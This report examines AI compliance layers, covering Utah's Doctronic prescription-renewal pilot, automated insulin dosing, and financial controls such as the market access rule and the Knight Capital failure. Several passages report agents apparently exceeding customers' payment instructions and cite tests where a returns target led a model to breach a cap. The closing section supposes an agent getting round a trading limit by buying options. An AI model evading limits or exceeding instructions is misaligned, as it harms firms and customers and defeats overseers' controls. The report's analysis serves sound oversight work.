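Utah took a different route by waiving some of its own laws. In January 2026 the telehealth company Doctronic began offering residents renewals of about 190 medicines, which now cost $4 each. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". A renewal has four steps:

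1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the medicine's label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. A chatbot asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It also asks whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests.
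4. The AI approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Approved renewals go to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that they came from an AI.

The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It must call in a doctor if it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication or a case that exceeds its complexity thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

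Human review decreases in three phases. Doctors check the first 250 cases before the prescription goes to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients overall, while Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests for each group of medicines. The agreement lists at least nine groups, so counting by group would require at least 2,250 advance checks instead of 250. It would also prevent checks on allergy tablets from counting towards permission to renew blood thinners without advance review.

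The last phase provides little protection for individual patients. If ten of 1,000 monthly renewals were unsafe, a random sample of 5% to 10% would include at most one on average, and the patient might already have taken the medicine. Sampling can reveal common faults over several months, but it cannot prevent rare ones.

The pilot has most of the parts of a compliance layer, each with a weakness:

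| Part | What the pilot has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | A list of medicines and a ban on new prescriptions and dose changes | The agreement doesn't define when a case is too complex |
| Observation | Pharmacy records, a photo and the patient's answers | Test results and doctors' notes may be missing |
| Decision point | A doctor at first, then the AI's own escalation rules | In later phases, only the pharmacist checks each renewal from outside |
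| Fallback | A Doctronic doctor takes over | The AI has to recognise that it needs one |
| Audit record | A log of every decision | The state waived the duty to give patients a medical record from the AI |
| Evidence | Doctors' reviews and monthly reports to the state | The agreement names measures but sets no pass marks |

While a doctor approves every renewal, the AI can't send an unsafe one by itself. The most important change comes when that phase ends, because the system built to complete renewals then also decides which cases need a doctor. Doctronic's monitoring software, which includes a language model that evaluates the conversations, may catch some mistakes, but the agreement doesn't require an independent check that could stop a prescription.

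### What Utah waived

Utah agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions under the agreement. The AI is also exempt from some of the duties of telehealth providers, including keeping and providing a medical record for each patient. Doctors who act only as the named prescriber on these renewals and don't deal with the patient are protected from state discipline for doing so.

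The waiver does not remove a patient's right to sue, and Utah can't waive federal law. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether it had sought the FDA's permission. Its AI deals directly with patients, so it can't use the exemption for decision support. But the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

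### Blood tests the AI cannot see

A Surescripts record shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys are failing. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues note that public materials don't show that Doctronic's AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

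Doctronic's list includes levothyroxine, the thyroid drug that requires a TSH test. Suppose 1,000 patients ask to renew it, and 100 of them don't have a recent normal result. Without the results or other information about them, the AI can renew for everyone and miss 100 violations, or refuse everyone and make 900 false blocks. If it asks patients whether they have a recent normal result, and nine in ten of those with and without one answer correctly, it misses 10 violations and makes 90 false blocks. But patients are more likely to remember having a test than to know whether the result was normal.

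Utah's May memo lists three responses to the missing data. The state could require access to the patient's health record or a free video visit with a clinician, recommend these but let patients decline, or change nothing. The office chose the second option. It argues that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew medicines with limited information, and that a strict requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, including an estimated 22% of Utah adults.

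This comparison is partly fair. The memo concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know them, and that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The memo's other main argument is that the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of levothyroxine or with the memo's own recommendations. For apixaban, the office wants current laboratory results on file before each release, questions about bleeding, and a doctor's visit at about day 90. It also wants a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone, and it recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

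These recommendations are much better rules for a machine than "escalate complex cases" because they specify the facts and time limits. For long-term use of the steroid prednisone, the office recommends a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that. It doesn't say what should happen if a patient misses a visit, although stopping prednisone suddenly can be dangerous.

### The medical board asks Utah to stop

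On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after its launch. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that a patient who keeps refilling without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

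The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state could also change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals.

The reply is convincing about the patients using the service in April. But the board objected to renewals without a doctor's judgement, and the first phase was meant to find out whether the state could allow them. The board's position also has a weakness, because not every ordinary refill gets the careful assessment it describes. According to the May memo, doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. The fairest comparison would test the AI against those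 doctors on the same patients.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), originally published by *JAMA Health Forum*, was more favourable, calling the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

### What the results show

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders were among its authors. The study also tested a different task, since patients with a new complaint give the AI different information than patients renewing a prescription.

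In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, doctors disagreed with six or seven of the AI's renewal recommendations. Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement and no adverse events.

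Some disagreements may have been trivial. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none of the disagreements Doctronic had analysed posed more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

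Another problem with the agreement figures is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, judging decisions the AI had already made. Experiments on automation bias suggest that seeing the AI's decision first makes people more likely to agree with it. A shadow deployment, with doctors deciding first, would have given a cleaner comparison at little extra risk.

In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data from Doctronic's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. The state is using ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, to review the company's figures.

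The AI completed about a quarter of requests, which could mean that it is properly cautious or that it isn't very useful. The other requests may have gone to doctors, involved medicines outside the list or ended when patients gave up. The 13 flags amount to a little over 2% of the nearly 600 completed renewals, but the rate would be higher if reviewers checked only some of them.

No adverse events have been reported, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. Even 600 renewals without harm would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.5%. Where doctors reviewed the decisions first, the lack of reported harm is also better evidence about the AI and the doctors together than about the AI alone. And a patient who has a stroke months later may not connect it with a renewal or tell Doctronic.

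### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor makes a harmful mistake with a prescription renewal, the patient knows whom to complain about, and the doctor can lose their licence. Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties in the Utah arrangement: the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. The contracted doctor reviewed earlier requests but may never have seen the one that caused the harm.

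Doctronic's terms made this worse. In its May memo, the state identified a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a damages cap of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages, denied a doctor-patient relationship and required individual arbitration. The agreement with the state preserves patients' legal rights, but such terms can make those rights hard to use.

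Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, which gives an injured patient a possible source of compensation. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* cites health law professor Michelle Mello, who says courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. She considers most of the medicines in the pilot low-risk but warns that one accepted use of AI can quickly lead to many more.

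Utah announced further pilots in October, for uses including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Another pilot, by the company Legion, has clearer rules than Doctronic's original agreement. Its AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. An auditor can test each trigger separately. But the AI still has to recognise them in what the patient writes, and someone in a manic episode may not describe it as one.

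### Automated insulin delivery

Some approved devices already change a patient's treatment without a doctor approving each change. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but too much insulin can make them unconscious or kill them. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through software that adjusts the dose.

The FDA authorised one such program, Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019. Every five minutes it predicts the wearer's glucose level 30 minutes ahead, in milligrams per decilitre, and in its normal mode follows fixed rules:

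| Predicted glucose | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Leaves it at the wearer's programmed rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The correction is only 60% of the dose the software calculates, which leaves a margin for a wrong prediction. If the software loses the sensor's signal for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the insulin rate that the wearer and their doctor programmed. This is better than stopping, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin.

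Control-IQ has a much easier task than Doctronic's AI. It controls one drug, and a sensor regularly measures glucose, the value that matters most. If it gives slightly too little insulin, later readings will show the effect and it can correct the dose. If Doctronic's AI wrongly renews a blood thinner, there may be no visible effect until the patient bleeds. Engineers can also model, at least roughly, how insulin affects glucose, but not what a patient will leave out of a chat.

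The evidence for Control-IQ is also stronger than the evidence for the Utah pilot. In 2019, Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of 168 people in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Control-IQ users increased the share of time their glucose was in the target range from 61% to 71%, or by about two and a half hours a day. The comparison group, which used a sensor and a pump without this automation, stayed at 59%. The Utah pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better with the AI than with an ordinary refill.

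Even strict dosing limits cover only the hazards their designers anticipated. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its insulin pump's phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down early. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Dosing limits could not protect these users because a pump without power delivers no insulin.

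## Requirements in financial risk control

Financial rules depend mostly on numbers in a firm's own ledgers, so a bank's checker usually has better facts than the one in Utah's prescription pilot. A bank's legal duties vary with what its agent does:

| Use | Main duty | When the check happens | What the customer may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and payments | Stop orders above set limits and payments to people under sanctions | Before the action | That the firm rejected the order or payment |
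| Credit decisions | Treat applicants lawfully and explain refusals | Before the decision goes out | The main reasons |
| Detecting fraud and money laundering | Report suspicious activity to the authorities | Often after the payment | Never that the bank has reported them |

Disclosure rules create a conflict for an agent that does more than one job. A US lender must tell an applicant why it refused a loan, but must not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report about the same person's account. The lender therefore needs an information barrier between the two tasks, like the one between a firm's advisers and its traders.

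### The market access rule

Since 2011, US stockbrokers have had to run something very close to a compliance layer under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The duty is the same whether a person, a fixed program or a language-model agent chose the trade.

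The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers most of what a compliance layer needs:

| Part of the layer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Credit or capital limits set in advance, and limits on an order's price and size |
| Observation | Total exposure for each customer and for the whole firm |
| Decision point | Rejection of bad orders before they enter the market |
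| Fallback | Only the rejection itself |
| Audit record | A written description of the controls, and immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff |
| Evidence that it works | A review at least once a year, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |

The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", even if a customer's software chooses the trades. This is close to Anderson's tamper-proof condition, since the trading software can't adjust its own limits. The broker can hand certain other checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but it stays responsible for those checks.

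The fallback is the least developed part, because simply rejecting a trade can leave a firm with an incomplete hedge. Each broker has to decide for itself which risk-reducing trades to allow.

### Why a limit on each order is not enough

Suppose a firm's trading agent may place orders of at most $1 million each, and its total exposure may not exceed $10 million. The agent keeps buying in orders of $0.9 million:

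| Order | Total if the layer allows it | Limit per order | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0.9 million | Pass | Pass |
| 2nd | $1.8 million | Pass | Pass |
| 11th | $9.9 million | Pass | Pass |
| 12th | $10.8 million | Pass | Refuse |

A checker that examined each order separately would pass the twelfth order and the hundredth. To enforce the total, the layer needs a running record. Let *E* be the value of completed purchases, *O* the value of orders still waiting in the market, and *q* the new order, all in millions of dollars. The layer allows the order if

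*q* ≤ 1 and *E* + *O* + *q* ≤ 10.

Leaving out *O* is an easy mistake. If only five of the first eleven orders have gone through, completed purchases come to $4.5 million. A layer that counted only completed purchases would allow the twelfth order, and the firm would exceed its limit once all twelve went through.

Timing can cause the same failure. Suppose the total is $9 million and two agents each propose an order of $0.9 million at the same moment. If the layer looks up the total for both orders before recording either, each order appears to bring it to $9.9 million, and the firm ends up at $10.8 million. The layer has to reserve the amount in the same step as approving the order.

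### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC found that Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US stock trading, broke the market access rule about a year after the rule took effect. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

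In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders with the switch set reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose requests Knight had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these requests were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

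SMARS produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them later. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

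The SEC identified several missing controls, any of which could have prevented or limited the loss:

| Missing control | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| A second person checking the installation | Found the eighth server before trading began |
| A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Stopped Power Peg when it went beyond a customer's order |
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders automatically | Stopped the trading once Knight reached the limit |
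| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Ended the incident well before 45 minutes |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but no software enforced it. The positions totalled $6.65 billion, which means they grew by about $2.5 million a second if the pace was even. An automatic block at that limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. Even a $200 million limit, which would have left much more room for ordinary trading, would have stopped them in under a minute and a half.

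Knight relied on people watching a screen that displayed positions after the trades. The screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, staff had also received 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Knight's long and short positions added up to about $6.65 billion, but subtracting the short positions from the long ones gives only $0.35 billion. A layer that limited this net figure would have missed most of the build-up.

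Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the error arose inside SMARS. An agent's compliance layer can fail in the same way if it approves the agent's plan but doesn't check the tool calls that follow.

The firm had also reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks went on using test data after the market opened. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3% of what the incident cost, so the trading loss was a much stronger reason to install controls than the penalty.

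### Europe's rules and the kill switch

The EU's algorithmic-trading rules, which have applied since January 2018, also require limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market. They go further than the US market access rule by regulating the trading program itself. Firms must test an algorithm before they first use it or substantially update it, and introduce it under preset limits. Their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

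EU firms also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so if Knight had stopped everything after five minutes, it would still have held unwanted positions of roughly $740 million. Another European control, which would probably have worked sooner, requires the system to disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person turns it back on.

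A firm that rents its agent's language model can meet the testing duty only if it finds out when the supplier changes the model.

### When the customer's agent belongs to someone else

A broker applies its own limits to a customer's trading program, so it doesn't have to trust the program. Banks often can't do the same with customers' payment agents, because many log in with the customer's password.

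JPMorgan Chase has blocked outside AI agents from directly accessing customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October 2026 that unrestricted access would put customers and the bank at unacceptable risk (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports similar restrictions at other large banks. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

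Blocking outside agents is reasonable while a bank can't tell an agent from a customer, but it also stops agents that pay bills correctly and protects the bank's own services from competition. A less drastic solution, along the lines of the market access rule, could be to give each outside agent its own credentials and a daily limit that only the bank can change. The limit would cap the damage, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the customer had wanted a particular payment.

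### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Specific reasons let people correct mistakes in their records and make unlawful discrimination easier to notice.

A lender that uses a simple points score can work out the reasons for a rejection by arithmetic. Suppose the lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 560. Compared with people who only just pass, the applicant lost 30 points for a missed payment, 8 for high card balances and 2 for a short time at the same address, so the missed payment is the main reason.

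A more complex model may not have a single correct ranking of factors. Suppose it deducts 30 points for a missed payment and another 40 only if an applicant has both high card balances and a new job. Either paying off the cards or staying longer in the job would restore all 40 points. Shapley values, a common method, assign 20 points to each of these two factors, so the missed payment ranks first. But paying off the cards would help this applicant more than removing the missed payment. The lender has to choose a method, test it and apply it consistently.

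The lender also can't choose a reason merely because it is on a standard form, according to a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a guide for bank risk staff, still treated the circular as current in April. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in 2025, after an Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

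An agent that decides on a loan and then writes its own explanation is a poor fit for these duties, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. In a safer design, the agent collects the documents, a fixed scoring model decides, and the compliance layer blocks any refusal letter whose reasons differ from the main factors in that model's decision. The agent can still misread a payslip, but an applicant whose letter gives "income too low" as the reason will at least know what to dispute.

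### What a false fraud alarm costs

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector stops many honest payments. How many it should stop depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, and *C* the cost of stopping an honest one. Blocking is worthwhile on average if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

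Suppose a bank is deciding whether to block a $100 card payment. If it counts only $2 of staff time for each false block, it should block any payment with a fraud probability above about 2%. But if the customer misses a train because the card failed, and the full cost is $20, the threshold rises to about 17%. A bank that counts only staff time would therefore block payments with a 5% fraud probability, although 19 out of 20 of those customers are honest and the blocks cost more than they save.

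Refund rules can also give banks a reason to stop more payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000. UK law now also lets banks delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 more hours, so they can investigate it without refusing it outright.

Mistaken suspicions of money laundering can be harder on customers, because secrecy rules can prevent the bank from explaining a frozen account well enough for the customer to correct the problem. Agents such as those at FNBO could shorten a customer's wait by researching alerts faster. They could also close a genuine alert by mistake, so a bank should have people re-examine a sample of the cases its agents close.

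Sanctions rules leave banks less room for trade-offs. A US bank can be liable for a prohibited payment even if it didn't know the recipient was on a sanctions list. It therefore has to screen payments before sending them and accept some delays for people who share a name with someone on the list.

### Model-risk rules in the United States and Canada

From 2011, US supervisors expected banks to manage their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and one other federal supervisor issued the same text. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

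Under the new guidance, reviewers validate a model by examining whether its design makes sense, comparing its results with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. They need enough expertise and independence to challenge the developers, and enough influence to get the model changed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

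The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. Applying this to the bank's payment system gives an odd result:

| Part of the system | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent that proposes payments | No, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI |
| The hand-written rule about payments over 50 dollars to new payees | No, because it is a fixed rule with no such theory behind it |
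| A statistical fraud score | Yes |

So the guidance covers neither the agent nor the simplest kind of compliance layer. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

Canada's *Guideline E-23* has a wider scope. Issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers and trust companies. It defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline applies whatever the technology. The definition also refers to judgmental assumptions, so it might even cover some hand-written rules.

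The Canadian definition still fits agents imperfectly. It describes a model as taking in data, processing it and presenting results in a form useful to the business. This fits a credit score that a loan officer reads, but an agent's result may be a payment that has already been made by the time anyone reads about it.

### What supervisors say about agents

US supervisors have asked about agents more than they have regulated them. According to Tolomia (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination by June 2026, mostly to find out what banks were doing with it. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, which oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

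On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that covers agents directly. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent presidential order, but the framework also covers ordinary systems. Under its main principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

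Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before it starts using an agent, including the data and systems the agent may access, the actions it could take and the circumstances that require human review or suspension. Designers of a compliance layer need this information. The law firm also points out that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements.

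British supervisors have mostly relied on general duties. The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and a named senior manager can be held accountable for failures in an area of the business. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the authorities' "wait and see" approach and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The model-risk principles that took effect in May 2024 apply only to UK banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital.

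Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly include AI agents. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final. The proposal is closer to the Canadian approach than to the American one because it covers credit models and agents under the same framework.

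### Records of what an agent did

US law already requires financial firms to keep many of the records an auditor would need, but for different periods:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| A consumer's credit application and the reasons for refusal | 25 months after the lender's decision notice |
| A broker's orders | Three years |
| A broker's written description of its market-access controls | Three years after it stops using that version |
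| A suspicious-activity report and its supporting documents | Five years after filing |
| Transactions covered by sanctions rules | Ten years |

The rule about written controls is especially useful because it keeps old versions available, so an examiner can judge an old order by the limits in force at the time. Since 2023, brokers have also been able to use electronic records that can be changed, provided that an audit trail allows someone to recreate the original. The audit trail serves much the same purpose as a tamper-evident log.

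None of these rules lists prompts, model versions or tool calls. If an agent's research leads a bank to report a customer, the agent's notes may count as supporting documents, which the bank must keep for five years. If the agent decides that an alert is harmless, the bank may have no report to attach the notes to. The bank should keep them anyway, because an investigator who later finds that the customer was laundering money will want to know why the agent closed the case.

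### Are the existing rules enough?

Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. There is a good case for this view. The market access rule, the duty to explain refusals and the sanctions laws all concern what a firm does, so they apply unchanged when an agent replaces a clerk. Knight also lacked controls that a rule already required, so a new rule for AI would not have helped.

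Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to act while federal agencies leave agents out of their guidance. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that banks now have to work out the risks of agents for themselves. Another in the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern agents.

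Model validation assumes that the model stays the same long enough for someone to study it, and that a person or a fixed process will use its estimate. Their stronger argument is that an agent may break both assumptions.

Firms that set trading limits also assume that the software won't look for a way around them. Power Peg only repeated an order, but an agent told to earn a high return might respond to the refusal of its twelfth order by buying options, contracts that can give it exposure to $5 million of shares for perhaps $200,000. A layer that counted only the purchase price would allow this. Ling and colleagues' tests suggest that a target for returns alone can lead a model to exceed a cap. The remedy is to define exposure properly, as good trading firms already do, but they have less time to find the gaps when they use an agent.

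A firm's own limits cannot control the combined effect of many agents acting alike. If 100 firms use the same model and each stays within a $10 million limit, they could still sell $1 billion of the same shares at once. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too far, but deposits have no such automatic pause. If customers' agents all moved savings out of a bank after the same rumour, every payment could pass every check and the bank could still run out of cash. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. For risks of this kind, regulators would need information from many banks at once, which no single bank's compliance layer can supply.
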